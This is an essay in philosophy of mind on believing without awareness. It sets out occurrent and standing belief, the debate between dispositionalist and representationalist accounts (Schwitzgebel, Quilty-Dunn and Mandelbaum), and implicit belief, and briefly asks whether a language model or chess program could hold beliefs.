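# Believing without being aware of it: standing belief, commitment and the attribution of beliefs to machines

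## What it means to believe something you are not thinking about

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief need not involve doubt, faith or long reflection, and most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief is usually classified as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that somebody takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. One person may hope that it will rain tomorrow, another may fear that it will, and a third may believe that it will.

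People think about only a few of their beliefs at once. They still hold the rest while they think about something else or sleep, and philosophers disagree about what it means to hold a belief at those times. The disagreement also bears on whether a machine could believe anything.

Beliefs are about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Galileo's belief that the earth moves is about the earth, and it is true or false depending on whether the earth moves. Beliefs also seem to be subject to a norm, or standard, of truth. Someone who believes that the bakery is open when it is shut has made a mistake, whereas someone who only wishes it were open has not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, some philosophers build this norm into the definition of belief, so that a state not subject to it would not be a belief.

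An occurrence is something that happens at a particular time, such as Corina running a mile this morning. A disposition is a readiness for something to happen under the right conditions. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" states a disposition, and it can be true while Corina is in bed. The British philosopher H. H. Price gave the example of a rubber band in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*. To call the band elastic is to make a series of conditional statements: if someone stretched it and let go, it would return to roughly its old length, and if someone bent it, to roughly its old shape. These statements can be true of a band that nobody ever stretches or bends.

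### Occurrent and standing belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought crosses his mind only now and then, perhaps when a colleague wears one. While he is thinking it, he has an occurrent belief. The rest of the time, he holds the same opinion as a standing belief. Similarly, a person might believe for most of their life that a certain descendant of Hegel came from Louisville, Kentucky, and hardly ever need the information.

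A standing belief need not last long. Some people keep the political beliefs of their schooldays for forty years, but Price pointed out that dispositions begin and end, as occurrences do, and that some are brief. For example, a piece of toast is good to eat for an hour at most. Similarly, a driver in hot weather may believe that the shimmer on the tarmac is water and give up the belief a moment later, on recognising a mirage.

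Many writers use "dispositional belief" to mean standing belief, but some use it to mean a belief whose content the mind has never stored. Neither usage commits a writer to dispositionalism, the theory that believing consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. A philosopher who thinks of memory as a store of sentences can also accept standing beliefs, as stored sentences that the person is not currently recalling.

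Some philosophers also reject the other half of the pair, occurrent belief. Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, argues that there are no occurrent beliefs. Tim Crane holds that beliefs cannot be conscious, because they persist when consciousness does not. He says the conscious judgement that plaid ties are hideous shares its content with Harry's belief and is evidence of it, but the belief remains after the judgement passes. Much of this is a dispute over a label. Stratman and Crane need not deny that Harry sometimes thinks the thought, and we need names for both the thought and the lasting opinion.

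### The argument from sleep, number and action

The most direct argument that belief does not require awareness comes from sleep. In the Gifford Lectures' *Introduction*, Price considers a Mr Jones who believes some proposition and then turns to another subject or falls asleep. If believing were only a mental event, Jones would stop believing the proposition at that moment. He would lose most of his opinions every night and presumably regain them in the morning without having learned anything.

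Price was comparing two rival accounts of belief, and defenders of both accept this argument. According to the older account, which he traced through Locke, Hume and Newman, believing is an experience that a person can notice by introspection. According to the newer one, it is a disposition, and there are no acts of believing. Defenders of the older account still have to allow that a man can believe from January to February that Oxford will win the boat race. They explain this by saying that he would have the experience of assenting if he considered the matter at any time in those weeks. They take the experience to be primary and the standing belief derivative, but they do not deny that he has the belief while he is asleep.

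Replying to Crane in *Conscious Belief*, Pitt (2016) disputes that a temporarily unconscious person literally believes anything. On Pitt's view, saying that she does is like saying "she sings well" of someone who is not singing, which describes how she sings when she does.

"She sings well" is true of a sleeping soprano and false of her sleeping neighbour who cannot hold a tune, so something distinguishes the two women even while both are silent. The sleeping Jones likewise differs from a sleeper who has never heard of the proposition. Pitt can accept this difference and still deny that Jones believes the proposition while asleep. But it is hard to see why the denial would apply only to sleepers. A mother choosing a sandwich would not, strictly speaking, believe that her children are at school unless she happened to be thinking about it. That is a large revision of the ordinary concept of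 belief, and the analogy with singing does not seem enough to justify it.

The argument from number shows how large this revision is. In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke distinguished actual knowledge, in which the mind has the relevant ideas in view, from habitual knowledge, which a person has kept in memory and would confidently assent to again on reflection. Locke held that people can think distinctly of only one thing at a time, so if actual knowledge were the only kind, even the most learned person would know only one truth. On the traditional view that knowing something includes believing it, the argument also applies to belief. Locke's figure of one may be too low, but the argument requires only that a person can attend to far fewer things than she believes. The names of her acquaintances and the layout of her town are enough to establish that.

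Beliefs also explain actions that people perform without reflecting. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. She need not have told herself that there is beer in the fridge, and she may have been talking about something else as she crossed the kitchen. If the belief helps to explain the walk, she had it while her attention was elsewhere. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes offers one way to understand this. Thirst triggers the walk, and the standing belief is part of the arrangement that makes thirst lead to the fridge rather than the bathroom tap.

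This argument is easier to resist than the other two. One could reply that Sydney did have the thought, but too briefly to remember it, or that her walk to the fridge was mere habit, closer to knowing how to ride a bicycle than to believing a proposition. The second reply is weaker if Sydney would have stayed in her chair on hearing that her brother had finished the beer. Beliefs typically respond to news of that kind, whereas if she had been acting from habit alone, she would have gone to the fridge anyway.

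Freud (1912) describes a more dramatic case in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*. The physician Hippolyte Bernheim would order a hypnotised person to perform an action half an hour after waking. The person woke, remembered nothing of the hypnosis, and at the set time felt an impulse to perform the action and did so, without knowing why. Freud concluded that the idea of the order was "active and unconscious at the same time". An order is not a belief, and Freud admitted that the effect was artificial, so the experiment supports only the general point that a mental state can guide what a person does while they are unaware of it.

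### The limit of the argument

These considerations refute the claim that whenever a person believes something, she is aware of it at that time. Because the claim covers every belief at every moment, a single counterexample refutes it, and anyone asleep has thousands of beliefs she is not aware of.

These cases do not refute the weaker claim that anyone who believes something must be conscious at some time. Jones wakes up, Sydney is already awake, and Bernheim's patient was awake when the impulse came. The argument therefore does not yet show that a being that is never conscious could have beliefs.

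In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore defend psychologists who posit unconscious mental states against the philosopher John Searle, who ties all such states to potential consciousness. Yet they find it plausible, at least at first sight, that there could be no "intentional zombie", a creature that has states with content but has no conscious states and could not have any. They add that psychology does not need one, because the unconscious states that psychologists posit belong, as far as anyone knows, to creatures that are conscious some of the time. In their view, nobody has explained why an intentional zombie would be impossible, if it is. Further examples of sleeping or distracted people will not settle the question, because such people are conscious at least some of the time.

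### Four contrasts

Writers often confuse four distinctions about belief, including the one between occurrent and standing belief. Another is between explicit and implicit belief. A belief is explicit if the mind stores its exact content, and implicit if the mind does not store it but the person still counts as believing it, usually because it follows quickly from what she does store. For example, someone who has learned that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than eleven.

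"Unconscious" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, it covers everything outside awareness at the moment, including every standing belief. Freud also wanted a stronger sense, which he reserved for ideas that stay out of consciousness however strong they become. He called latent ideas that can easily return to mind "foreconscious". Wakefield (2018), in *"Unconscious" as "Mental and Not Conscious"*, argues that Freud's case for unconscious states in the weak sense rests on ordinary phenomena such as memory and does not depend on his theory of repression. One can therefore accept standing beliefs and reject psychoanalysis. In this section, a belief is conscious if its owner can call it to mind by considering the question, and unconscious otherwise.

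A belief is acknowledged if the person is willing to say they hold it. Acknowledgement matters most when believing something also commits a person to it, because people do not always admit their commitments.

The four contrasts are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but they can vary separately. For example, Tomas keeps a shop that is losing money.

| Tomas's situation | Occurrent or standing | Explicit or implicit | Conscious or unconscious | Acknowledged or not |
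|---|---|---|---|---|
| He read it in his accountant's letter and would tell anyone who asked. He is asleep. | Standing | Explicit | Conscious | Acknowledged |
| The same, but he is thinking about it over breakfast. | Occurrent | Explicit | Conscious | Acknowledged |
| He remembers his monthly takings and his monthly costs but has never compared them. He would say yes at once if asked. | Standing | Implicit | Conscious | Acknowledged |
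| He lies awake thinking about it and would not admit it to anyone. | Occurrent | Explicit | Conscious | Unacknowledged |
| He read the letter and has stopped ordering stock, yet when he asks himself how business is, the answer that comes is "fine". His wife points to his behaviour, and he concedes that he must believe it. | Standing | Explicit | Unconscious | Acknowledged |

The last case is the most open to dispute. Other people are sometimes better placed than we are to recognise our attitudes, especially when the truth would embarrass us. But Tomas concedes the belief much as he might accept a diagnosis, so this may not be a full avowal. D. H. Finkelstein proposed that a belief is conscious if its owner can express it simply by ascribing it to himself. Tomas seems unable to do this, since he is reporting a finding about himself. A reply, *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious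 and unconscious belief* (2004), requires instead that the person has actually ascribed the belief to himself, without relying on evidence about his behaviour. Tomas fails this test too, but it is a demanding one. Most people have never ascribed to themselves most of what they believe, so a great many harmless standing beliefs would count as unconscious.

One might also question the word "standing" in that row, since the belief is keeping Tomas from ordering stock. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, argues that occurrent states are active states, whether or not they are conscious. By that definition, Tomas's belief would presumably be occurrent. In the more common usage, an occurrent belief is one the person is currently thinking about, so Tomas's belief is a standing one even though it is affecting what he does.

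### Three things "awareness" can mean

Saying that someone believes something without being aware of it may mean, first, that she is not thinking of it, as when Jones falls asleep. Thinking of a proposition is also not enough for believing it, since a person can consider it and remain neutral or reject it.

Awareness may also mean knowing that one has the belief. A toddler who looks for a ball behind the sofa plausibly believes that it is there, but may have no opinion about her own beliefs. Adults can also be unsure what they believe. If belief is an experience open to introspection, a person can find out what he believes by considering the proposition and noticing whether he assents. Price explained in the Gifford Lectures that the person cannot find out this way if belief is a disposition, a consequence Price called "perhaps rather disturbing". The person can observe some of the events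 in which the disposition shows itself, but has to infer the disposition from them, much as people learn by experience that they are timid or quick to blame others.

In a third sense, to be aware is to be a conscious subject, which is a property of the whole creature. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, distinguish the consciousness of a creature from the consciousness of a particular mental state, and both from being conscious of something. Berger, in *Kinds of Consciousness*, adds introspective consciousness, which is close to knowing that one has a belief. The usual definition of creature consciousness, also given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is being awake as opposed to asleep or in a coma. That is too narrow here, because a sleeper is still the sort of being that has experiences at other times. Jones still has the broader property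 of being conscious at some time or other.

A language model, a computer program trained to produce text, can give the traditional date of Rome's founding though it may never have been conscious of anything. Could it have a standing belief about that date, as a sleeping historian does? Or does the historian count as a believer only because she is a conscious subject who will wake up?

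## Stored contents or dispositions: what a standing belief consists in

Sydney already believes that there is beer in the fridge while she is on the sofa talking about something else, before she gets up to fetch one. Philosophers disagree about what makes this true. Some think that her mind must have stored something. Others think that it depends on how she is ready to act, think and feel, regardless of what her mind has stored.

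### Four accounts of one belief

According to representationalism, Sydney's mind contains a representation that means there is beer in the fridge, and uses it in the way characteristic of belief. The representation stays in memory while she talks about other things. When she wants a beer, she retrieves the representation, and the belief is occurrent until she moves on. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that these representations were sentences in a "language of thought" that all humans share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view of belief to a robot that stores a sentence of machine code meaning that water is H2O, and looks it up when somebody asks what water is made of.

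Fodor argued that anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger, which we would expect if thoughts have reusable parts, as sentences do. Some other representationalists think beliefs are more like maps than sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, but someone who rewrites one sentence still has to work out how the others should change.

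Having the representation is not enough for belief, since Sydney could have the same representation and merely hope that there is beer. Representationalists often say that a believed sentence is in the "belief box" and a desired one in the "desire box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, explain that the boxes stand for different uses of a representation, not places in the mind. But they hold that the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense as a computer stores data.

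On the traditional version of dispositionalism, which R. B. Braithwaite and Ruth Marcus defended, Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge if she is disposed to act as though there is. She would go to the fridge if she wanted a beer, agree if someone said there was beer in it, and show surprise if she found none. She can have these dispositions while sitting on the sofa, just as Price's rubber band is elastic while nobody is stretching it.

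Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a more liberal version. To the behavioural dispositions he adds phenomenal ones, which are dispositions to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised as well as looking it, and cognitive ones, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Together these make up what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Sydney has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel compares this to being hot-tempered, which consists in dispositions such as being quick to anger and slow to cool off after a fight.

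Interpretationists also look for patterns in behaviour, but they focus on how an outside observer could interpret them. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can predict a diver's path from physics and a jogger's rising pulse from the function of the heart. Neither method helps much in predicting that Sydney will walk to the fridge. To predict that, we attribute to her a desire for beer and a belief about where it is, and assume she will act rationally. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that this method captures well.

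Donald Davidson imagined an observer trying to learn an unfamiliar language by watching a speaker. To understand the words, the observer also has to work out what the speaker believes and wants. On Davidson's view, a believer is a being that an observer could in principle interpret in this way. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations might fit someone equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which interpretation gives the person's real beliefs.

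### Two objections to dispositionalism

The belief that it is raining leads people to pick up an umbrella only when they also have other beliefs and desires, such as a desire to stay dry and a belief that umbrellas keep rain off. Roderick Chisholm raised this objection in 1957 against philosophers who hoped to analyse beliefs entirely in terms of outward behaviour. Whatever behaviour they choose, they have to add conditions about the person's other beliefs and desires, so their analysis still relies on the mental states it was meant to replace. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, give the example of Socrates, who drank from the cup although he knew it held enough hemlock to kill him.

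The other standard objection to dispositionalism is that people can have beliefs they cannot show or would rather hide. A person who has just become paralysed still has beliefs. So does a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. A dispositionalist could reply that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed, but adding a special condition for every such case makes the theory very unwieldy.

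Schwitzgebel answers Chisholm by giving up the attempt to analyse belief without referring to beliefs. He wants to say when it is correct to ascribe a particular belief to someone, and he can mention her other beliefs in doing so without arguing in a circle. The liberal reply about the Muscovite is that he still matches much of the stereotype, because he condemns the purges in silent inner speech and privately feels disapproval.

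Dispositions hold only other things being equal, so Schwitzgebel allows for conditions that excuse a person from showing them. Joe, for example, is too stingy with his beer to admit to a guest that he has any. This does not count against his believing that there is beer in the fridge, because once the guest has gone he will behave like anyone else who believes it. If Joe denied having beer when he understood the question and had no wish to lie, we would expect him to go wrong in other ways too, and would conclude that he did not realise it was there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule separates good excuses from bad ones. He thinks the same is true of the generalisation that Los Angeles traffic slows down at five o'clock, which is still useful.

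These replies seem to me to meet both objections as they stand, but they explain beliefs by way of other mental states. Many philosophers wanted a theory of belief to help explain how a purely physical thing could have a mind, and such an account does not get them much further. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* partly meets this concern. He suggests that one could in principle define all the cognitive dispositions together, by their places in a network of behaviour and experience, but experience would still be part of the definition.

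### Judging one thing and acting on another

Dispositionalism has the odd consequence that the thought that crosses Sydney's mind as she stands up cannot be a belief, because the thought is an event and believing is being disposed in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict dispositionalist may have to say that there are no occurrent beliefs. On this view there are only judgements, momentary acts of affirming something, which normally manifest beliefs much as breaking manifests the fragility of a glass.

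Someone can sincerely judge that something is true without having most of the dispositions that go with believing it. Schwitzgebel gives several examples in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. One is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when other students do. Her bias also affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

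Ben's case is less serious. He reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he needs another route. He drives towards the bridge the next morning, and again the morning after.

Schwitzgebel calls both of these in-between cases of believing, in which it is not quite right to say that the person has the belief or that she lacks it. He compares them to the case of Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A careful answer to whether Villia is honest would describe when she is and when she isn't. A simple answer may be good enough for some purposes. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equal. A Black student advising another about Juliet's class could reasonably say that she doesn't. Juliet is quite sure of her opinion when she argues for it,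 so her case is not one of moderate confidence.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet simply believes in equality. She would attribute Juliet's biased reactions to an "alief", an automatic or habitual pattern of response that can conflict with what a person believes. For example, someone standing on a glass floor high above the ground may tremble while believing that the floor will hold. Gendler argues that beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change in response to habit. Aaron Zimmerman reaches a similar verdict about people like Ben, because nobody would call Ben ignorant or try to persuade him by argument that the bridge is closed.

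Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is too sharp. When he starts parking in a new car park, he may begin walking in the new direction straight away, without thinking about it. Sincere opinions can also be stubborn, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up Juliet's opinion if good evidence against it appeared. So habits and opinions both respond to evidence to some extent, but they still differ in degree. A single email changed what Ben would say about the bridge, but a wasted trip did not change where he drove the next day. Alief therefore seems a reasonable diagnosis for Ben. It fits Juliet less well, because her bias includes considered opinions about particular essays and job applicants, which look like beliefs.

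Schwitzgebel also has a moral reason for resisting Gendler's view. He thinks that if we believe whatever we sincerely avow, we can too easily regard ourselves as free of racism. This is a good reason to pay attention to how people behave, but a weaker reason to describe that behaviour in terms of belief, since Gendler can criticise Juliet's aliefs without calling them beliefs.

Representationalists can say instead that Juliet has two conflicting beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which need not be consistent with one another. They cite David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On their view, Juliet retrieves her egalitarian belief when she plans or speaks, and her racist belief guides her less deliberate behaviour. Schwitzgebel objects that saying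 she believes both is confusing unless we explain in which respects she acts on each, and that this explanation is already the in-between answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that their answer also describes how her mind works, which a list of dispositions does not.

Moore and Botterill are also representationalists, but they are more cautious about Juliet. In the version of the case they discuss, she professes that all races are equally beautiful, and they doubt that the state behind her contrary reactions is the same kind of thing as her conscious belief. They compare it to the processing in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can steer around objects they say they cannot see. They think that Ben is either still guided by his old belief about the best route, or is half asleep, fails to retrieve the new belief and falls back on habit.

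David Hunter holds instead that people like Juliet believe what they repudiate, while Darrell Rowbottom thinks they change their minds from one setting to another. Schwitzgebel objects to Rowbottom's view by asking what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race.

The representationalist diagnoses have the advantage of distinguishing between losing a belief and failing to retrieve it. Moore and Botterill discuss a man who can no longer recall an old friend's name, Konstantin, but would pick it out of a list. Schwitzgebel would call this in-between belief too, yet it seems to have little in common with Juliet's case, and it is useful to know that the name is still in memory. But finding a representation in memory does not settle whether the person believes it. Schwitzgebel points out that the early stages of the visual system contain representations that nobody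 believes, and the major representationalist theories also require a belief to be integrated more widely with the rest of the mind. Juliet's two attitudes are each only partly integrated, so a representationalist could also treat her as an in-between case.

### The case for looking inside

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have a broader argument for representations, which is that a disposition needs something to trigger it. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it. Similarly, they argue, Sydney's disposition to fetch a beer cannot move her until a mental event sets it off, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to a given belief, so the underlying state would have to be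 psychological, which they think leads back to representations.

I find this argument less convincing than their others. Sydney's thirst is a mental event too, and it could be what Dretske would call the triggering cause of the walk. That leaves open how her standing belief contributes, but an explanation can be true even if it is incomplete.

Their experimental evidence is stronger. In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people sorted playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, so a person who sees a spade has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before putting it on the pile.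 A dispositionalist can report that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but this does not explain why.

An experiment on inference points the same way. Subjects read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then the experimenters flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. The flash made the subjects quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. The subjects seem to have drawn the inference unconsciously, and the form of the sentence seems to have determined which inference they drew.

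Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had subjects do a very boring task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next subjects that it was fun. Some were paid $20 for this lie and others $1. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas those who lied for $1 had to reconcile the lie with their belief that they were decent people, and did so by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

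This result is less of a problem for dispositionalists, because the subjects' ratings changed, and a dispositionalist too would count that as evidence of a change in belief. The card and inference experiments are harder to accommodate, because their results seem to depend on the form in which people hold the information. These experiments give good evidence that structured representations play a part in thinking, but they don't settle whether a belief consists in having such a representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that it does, because they think we should take beliefs to be whatever our best explanations of them require.

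Moore and Botterill add that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might leap out of bed to catch a train or pull the duvet over her head, and on a battlefield she might do something else. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly disposes most people to do anything except answer a quiz question. Moore and Botterill think philosophers overlook this because they choose examples like the belief that there is beer in the fridge, where most people's desires are similar. They hold that beliefs are information, and that what people do with information depends on everything else about them.

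Schwitzgebel does not think anyone could list all the relevant dispositions, but he says people can work out new ones when they need to. For example, a woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous would normally refuse to wear them, but she might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. This seems right, but we work out what she would do from what she thinks of dungarees and what she wants, so we seem to understand the content of her belief first and derive the dispositions from it. That supports Moore and Botterill, though it does not follow that her mind has to store the content as a separate item.

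### What matters about belief

Schwitzgebel gives these critics a more general answer, which he calls superficialism. He argues that whether someone has a belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on her neurons or the detailed organisation of her mind. The surface facts include her experiences and the conclusions she is ready to draw, as well as her behaviour. He thinks these facts are what we care about when we ask what people believe. For example, we want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that we can choose her a birthday present, or guess what she privately thinks of a new boyfriend who wears them.

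Schwitzgebel imagines that some of our friends turn out to have a very different internal organisation, although they act, think and feel as we do. We might say that they "schmelieve" things rather than believe them. We would then need another word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, and that word would be more useful for most purposes. He concludes that we should have used "belief" for what the two groups share all along.

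Superficialism is compatible with representations. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel imagines a theorist who insists that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E", since otherwise we could not explain extraverted behaviour. Something inside extraverts does explain their behaviour, and it might be a switch, but being an extravert does not mean having such a switch.

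Schwitzgebel also doubts that minds store contents as simple as "there's beer in the fridge". When Sydney gets up, does she retrieve that representation, or one meaning that there is lager in the fridge, or one meaning that there is beer in the kitchen? He calls this the problem of causal specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he argues that representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that a representation is present whenever a person has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they say exactly what the mind must store and how, they are making a risky guess about how minds work.

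Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would accept the risk. They regard what a person has stored as a question for experiment, and they expect people to confirm a stored content faster, other things being equal, than one they have to infer. Schwitzgebel concedes that if their picture of the mind were correct, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" their way. So the two sides disagree partly about how minds work and partly about what we want the word for. Experiments can help with the first disagreement, but we cannot learn from card-sorting times whether we should care more about Sydney's memory store or about what she will do and feel.

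### Creatures built differently

The choice between stored contents and dispositions matters more for creatures that are not built like us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the imaginary example of Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. Nobody knows what is inside him, but he behaves just like a human lawyer who believes that tax returns are normally due on 15 April.

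Traditional dispositionalists and interpretationists would both say that Rudolfo has this belief. Dennett accepted that even a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs, if its moves were hard to predict from its program but easy to predict by assuming that it wanted to protect its queen. For Schwitzgebel, the answer also depends on Rudolfo's experiences. He thinks Rudolfo has the belief if those experiences are like ours, but is at best an in-between case if he has none. Other philosophers dispute that beliefs require consciousness.

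Representationalists have to find out how Rudolfo works before they can say whether he has beliefs. He needs representations that play the right role, but not neurons, since Fodor's sentences could be stored in some other material. For Dretske, an internal state represents something if its function is to track that thing, and believers acquire some of their tracking systems by learning. A duplicate of Rudolfo assembled yesterday might therefore have no beliefs on Dretske's account, whereas on Schwitzgebel's it would not matter how the duplicate came to have its dispositions.

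Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also face a difficulty. They say that what makes a stored representation a belief is that it obeys the laws psychologists discover about belief, including those of dissonance, but psychologists discovered these laws by studying humans. Suppose that Rudolfo stores representations and reasons from them as we do, but contrary evidence never causes him any discomfort. It would be strange to conclude that he believes nothing. They could avoid this conclusion by relying only on more general laws, such as those of inference, but they would then have to explain why those laws are essential to belief and the others are not.

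Schwitzgebel also considers the opposite case, a creature whose internal organisation is as similar to ours as possible but who has none of the dispositions that go with finding plaid dungarees hideous. She would happily buy a pair, and she thinks no less of people who wear them. He says she does not find them hideous, whatever is inside her. Most representationalists could agree, because a representation that never affected what she did or concluded would not play the role of a belief.

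## Implicit belief: contents that were never stored

Some beliefs seem to have no representation of their own. A woman who has learned that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. If her mind stored each of these beliefs separately, her memory would have to hold an endless list for this one fact. And if astronomers announced a ninth planet, she would have to delete "fewer than nine" from the list while keeping all the others, but people do not seem to do this.

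The problem extends beyond numbers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of the claim that Ronald McDonald, the clown who advertises hamburgers, was not the president of the United States. Almost everyone would agree with this claim despite never having considered it.

Dispositionalists can accept an endless list of beliefs. Infinitely many conditional statements are true of Price's rubber band, one for each strength of pull, though none of them is stored in the band. Similarly, the woman is ready to agree that there are fewer than 4,012 planets without having that stored in her memory. The list is a problem for representationalists who think that every belief is stored separately.

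The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if beliefs are like maps, a person may not need to store each one separately, because a single map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on. But maps may supply too many beliefs. An accurate map of Sydney's town fixes the distance from her front door to every other door in it, and she surely does not have an opinion about each of those distances. Most representationalists say instead that Sydney explicitly believes that there are eight planets and implicitly believes the rest. They then have to say which of the many things she has not stored count as her beliefs.

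### Swift derivability

Dennett suggested that a person implicitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from her explicit beliefs. "Fewer than nine" easily meets this test, and so does the proposition about Ronald McDonald. A woman who knows a little arithmetic will also agree, after a second or two, that the number of planets is a cube, since eight is two cubed. Given a pencil and a minute, she can work out that the planets can be listed in 40,320 different orders. It would be odd to say that she had believed this all along, but no particular number of seconds separates what she believes from what she would have to work out. Hartry Field and William Lycan both discussed this lack of a sharp boundary between implicit belief and no belief. The boundary between explicit and implicit belief may still be exact, since the mind either has stored a content or has not.

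A vague boundary is not a strong objection by itself, because most useful words have one. A greater worry is that speed may be the wrong thing to measure. Tomas, the shopkeeper who remembers his monthly takings and costs but has never compared them, needs only a moment to work out that he is losing money. By Dennett's criterion he already believes it. But suppose he has gone on ordering stock as before, and the answer dismays him when somebody asks. He then seems to have learned something, even though the inference was quicker than the one about cubes. If he told his bank the week before that business was good, whether he was lying depends on whether he already believed he was losing money.

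Speed also depends on the person's condition. Jones derives nothing while asleep, so the criterion has to concern what he would derive if he were awake, and presumably also sober and paying attention. These additions are reasonable, but they turn implicit belief into a disposition to infer under suitable conditions. A representationalist who accepts the criterion therefore already explains much of what people believe partly by their dispositions.

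### Believing and being ready to believe

In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional (standing) beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. When a question comes up, someone with a standing belief retrieves it, while someone with only a disposition to believe forms a new belief. For example, a train passenger absorbed in a novel has not noticed that the seat opposite is green. She will believe that it is green as soon as she looks up, but she does not believe it while she is reading. Similarly, soft clay would become fragile if it were fired, but it is not fragile yet.

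This describes Tomas better than Dennett's criterion does. He had the information he needed and was ready to form the belief, but he didn't form it until somebody asked. The same treatment would shorten the woman's list of beliefs about planets, because until someone mentions the number 4,012, she is only ready to believe that there are fewer planets than that.

This is harder to say about "fewer than nine", because she might act on it. If she saw a poster with nine planets, she would notice the mistake at once. But her stored belief that there are eight, together with her ability to count, is enough to explain why she notices. Also crediting her with an implicit belief adds little to what we can predict or explain about her. It adds more in Tomas's case, because his explicit beliefs about takings and costs had not yet affected what he did about the shop.

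Dispositionalists cannot draw Audi's distinction by asking whether the person would assent, because Tomas and the woman would both give the right answer. But before Tomas makes the comparison, he is not disposed to worry or to cut his orders, and he is disposed to be surprised by the result. On Schwitzgebel's account, he therefore lacks much of the stereotype for believing that his shop is losing money. Representationalists can look for the differences in reaction time that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict. Researchers can also test whether a language model that has learned a fact gives correct answers about what follows from it.

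Psychologists often use "implicit" in another sense. In social psychology, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an implicit belief is typically an attitude that conflicts with what the person consciously endorses and that indirect tests reveal. Juliet's bias might be implicit in this sense even if her mind stores it word for word. Studies of implicit memory provide a clearer contrast with the planets example. Suppose someone memorises word pairs such as "bird" and "truck", cannot recall them two weeks later, but learns them faster the second time. He has retained something he cannot produce when asked, whereas the woman can answer "fewer than eleven" although it was probably never in her memory.

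### The chess program

Dennett also described a case with no stored content to derive anything from. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained nothing equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

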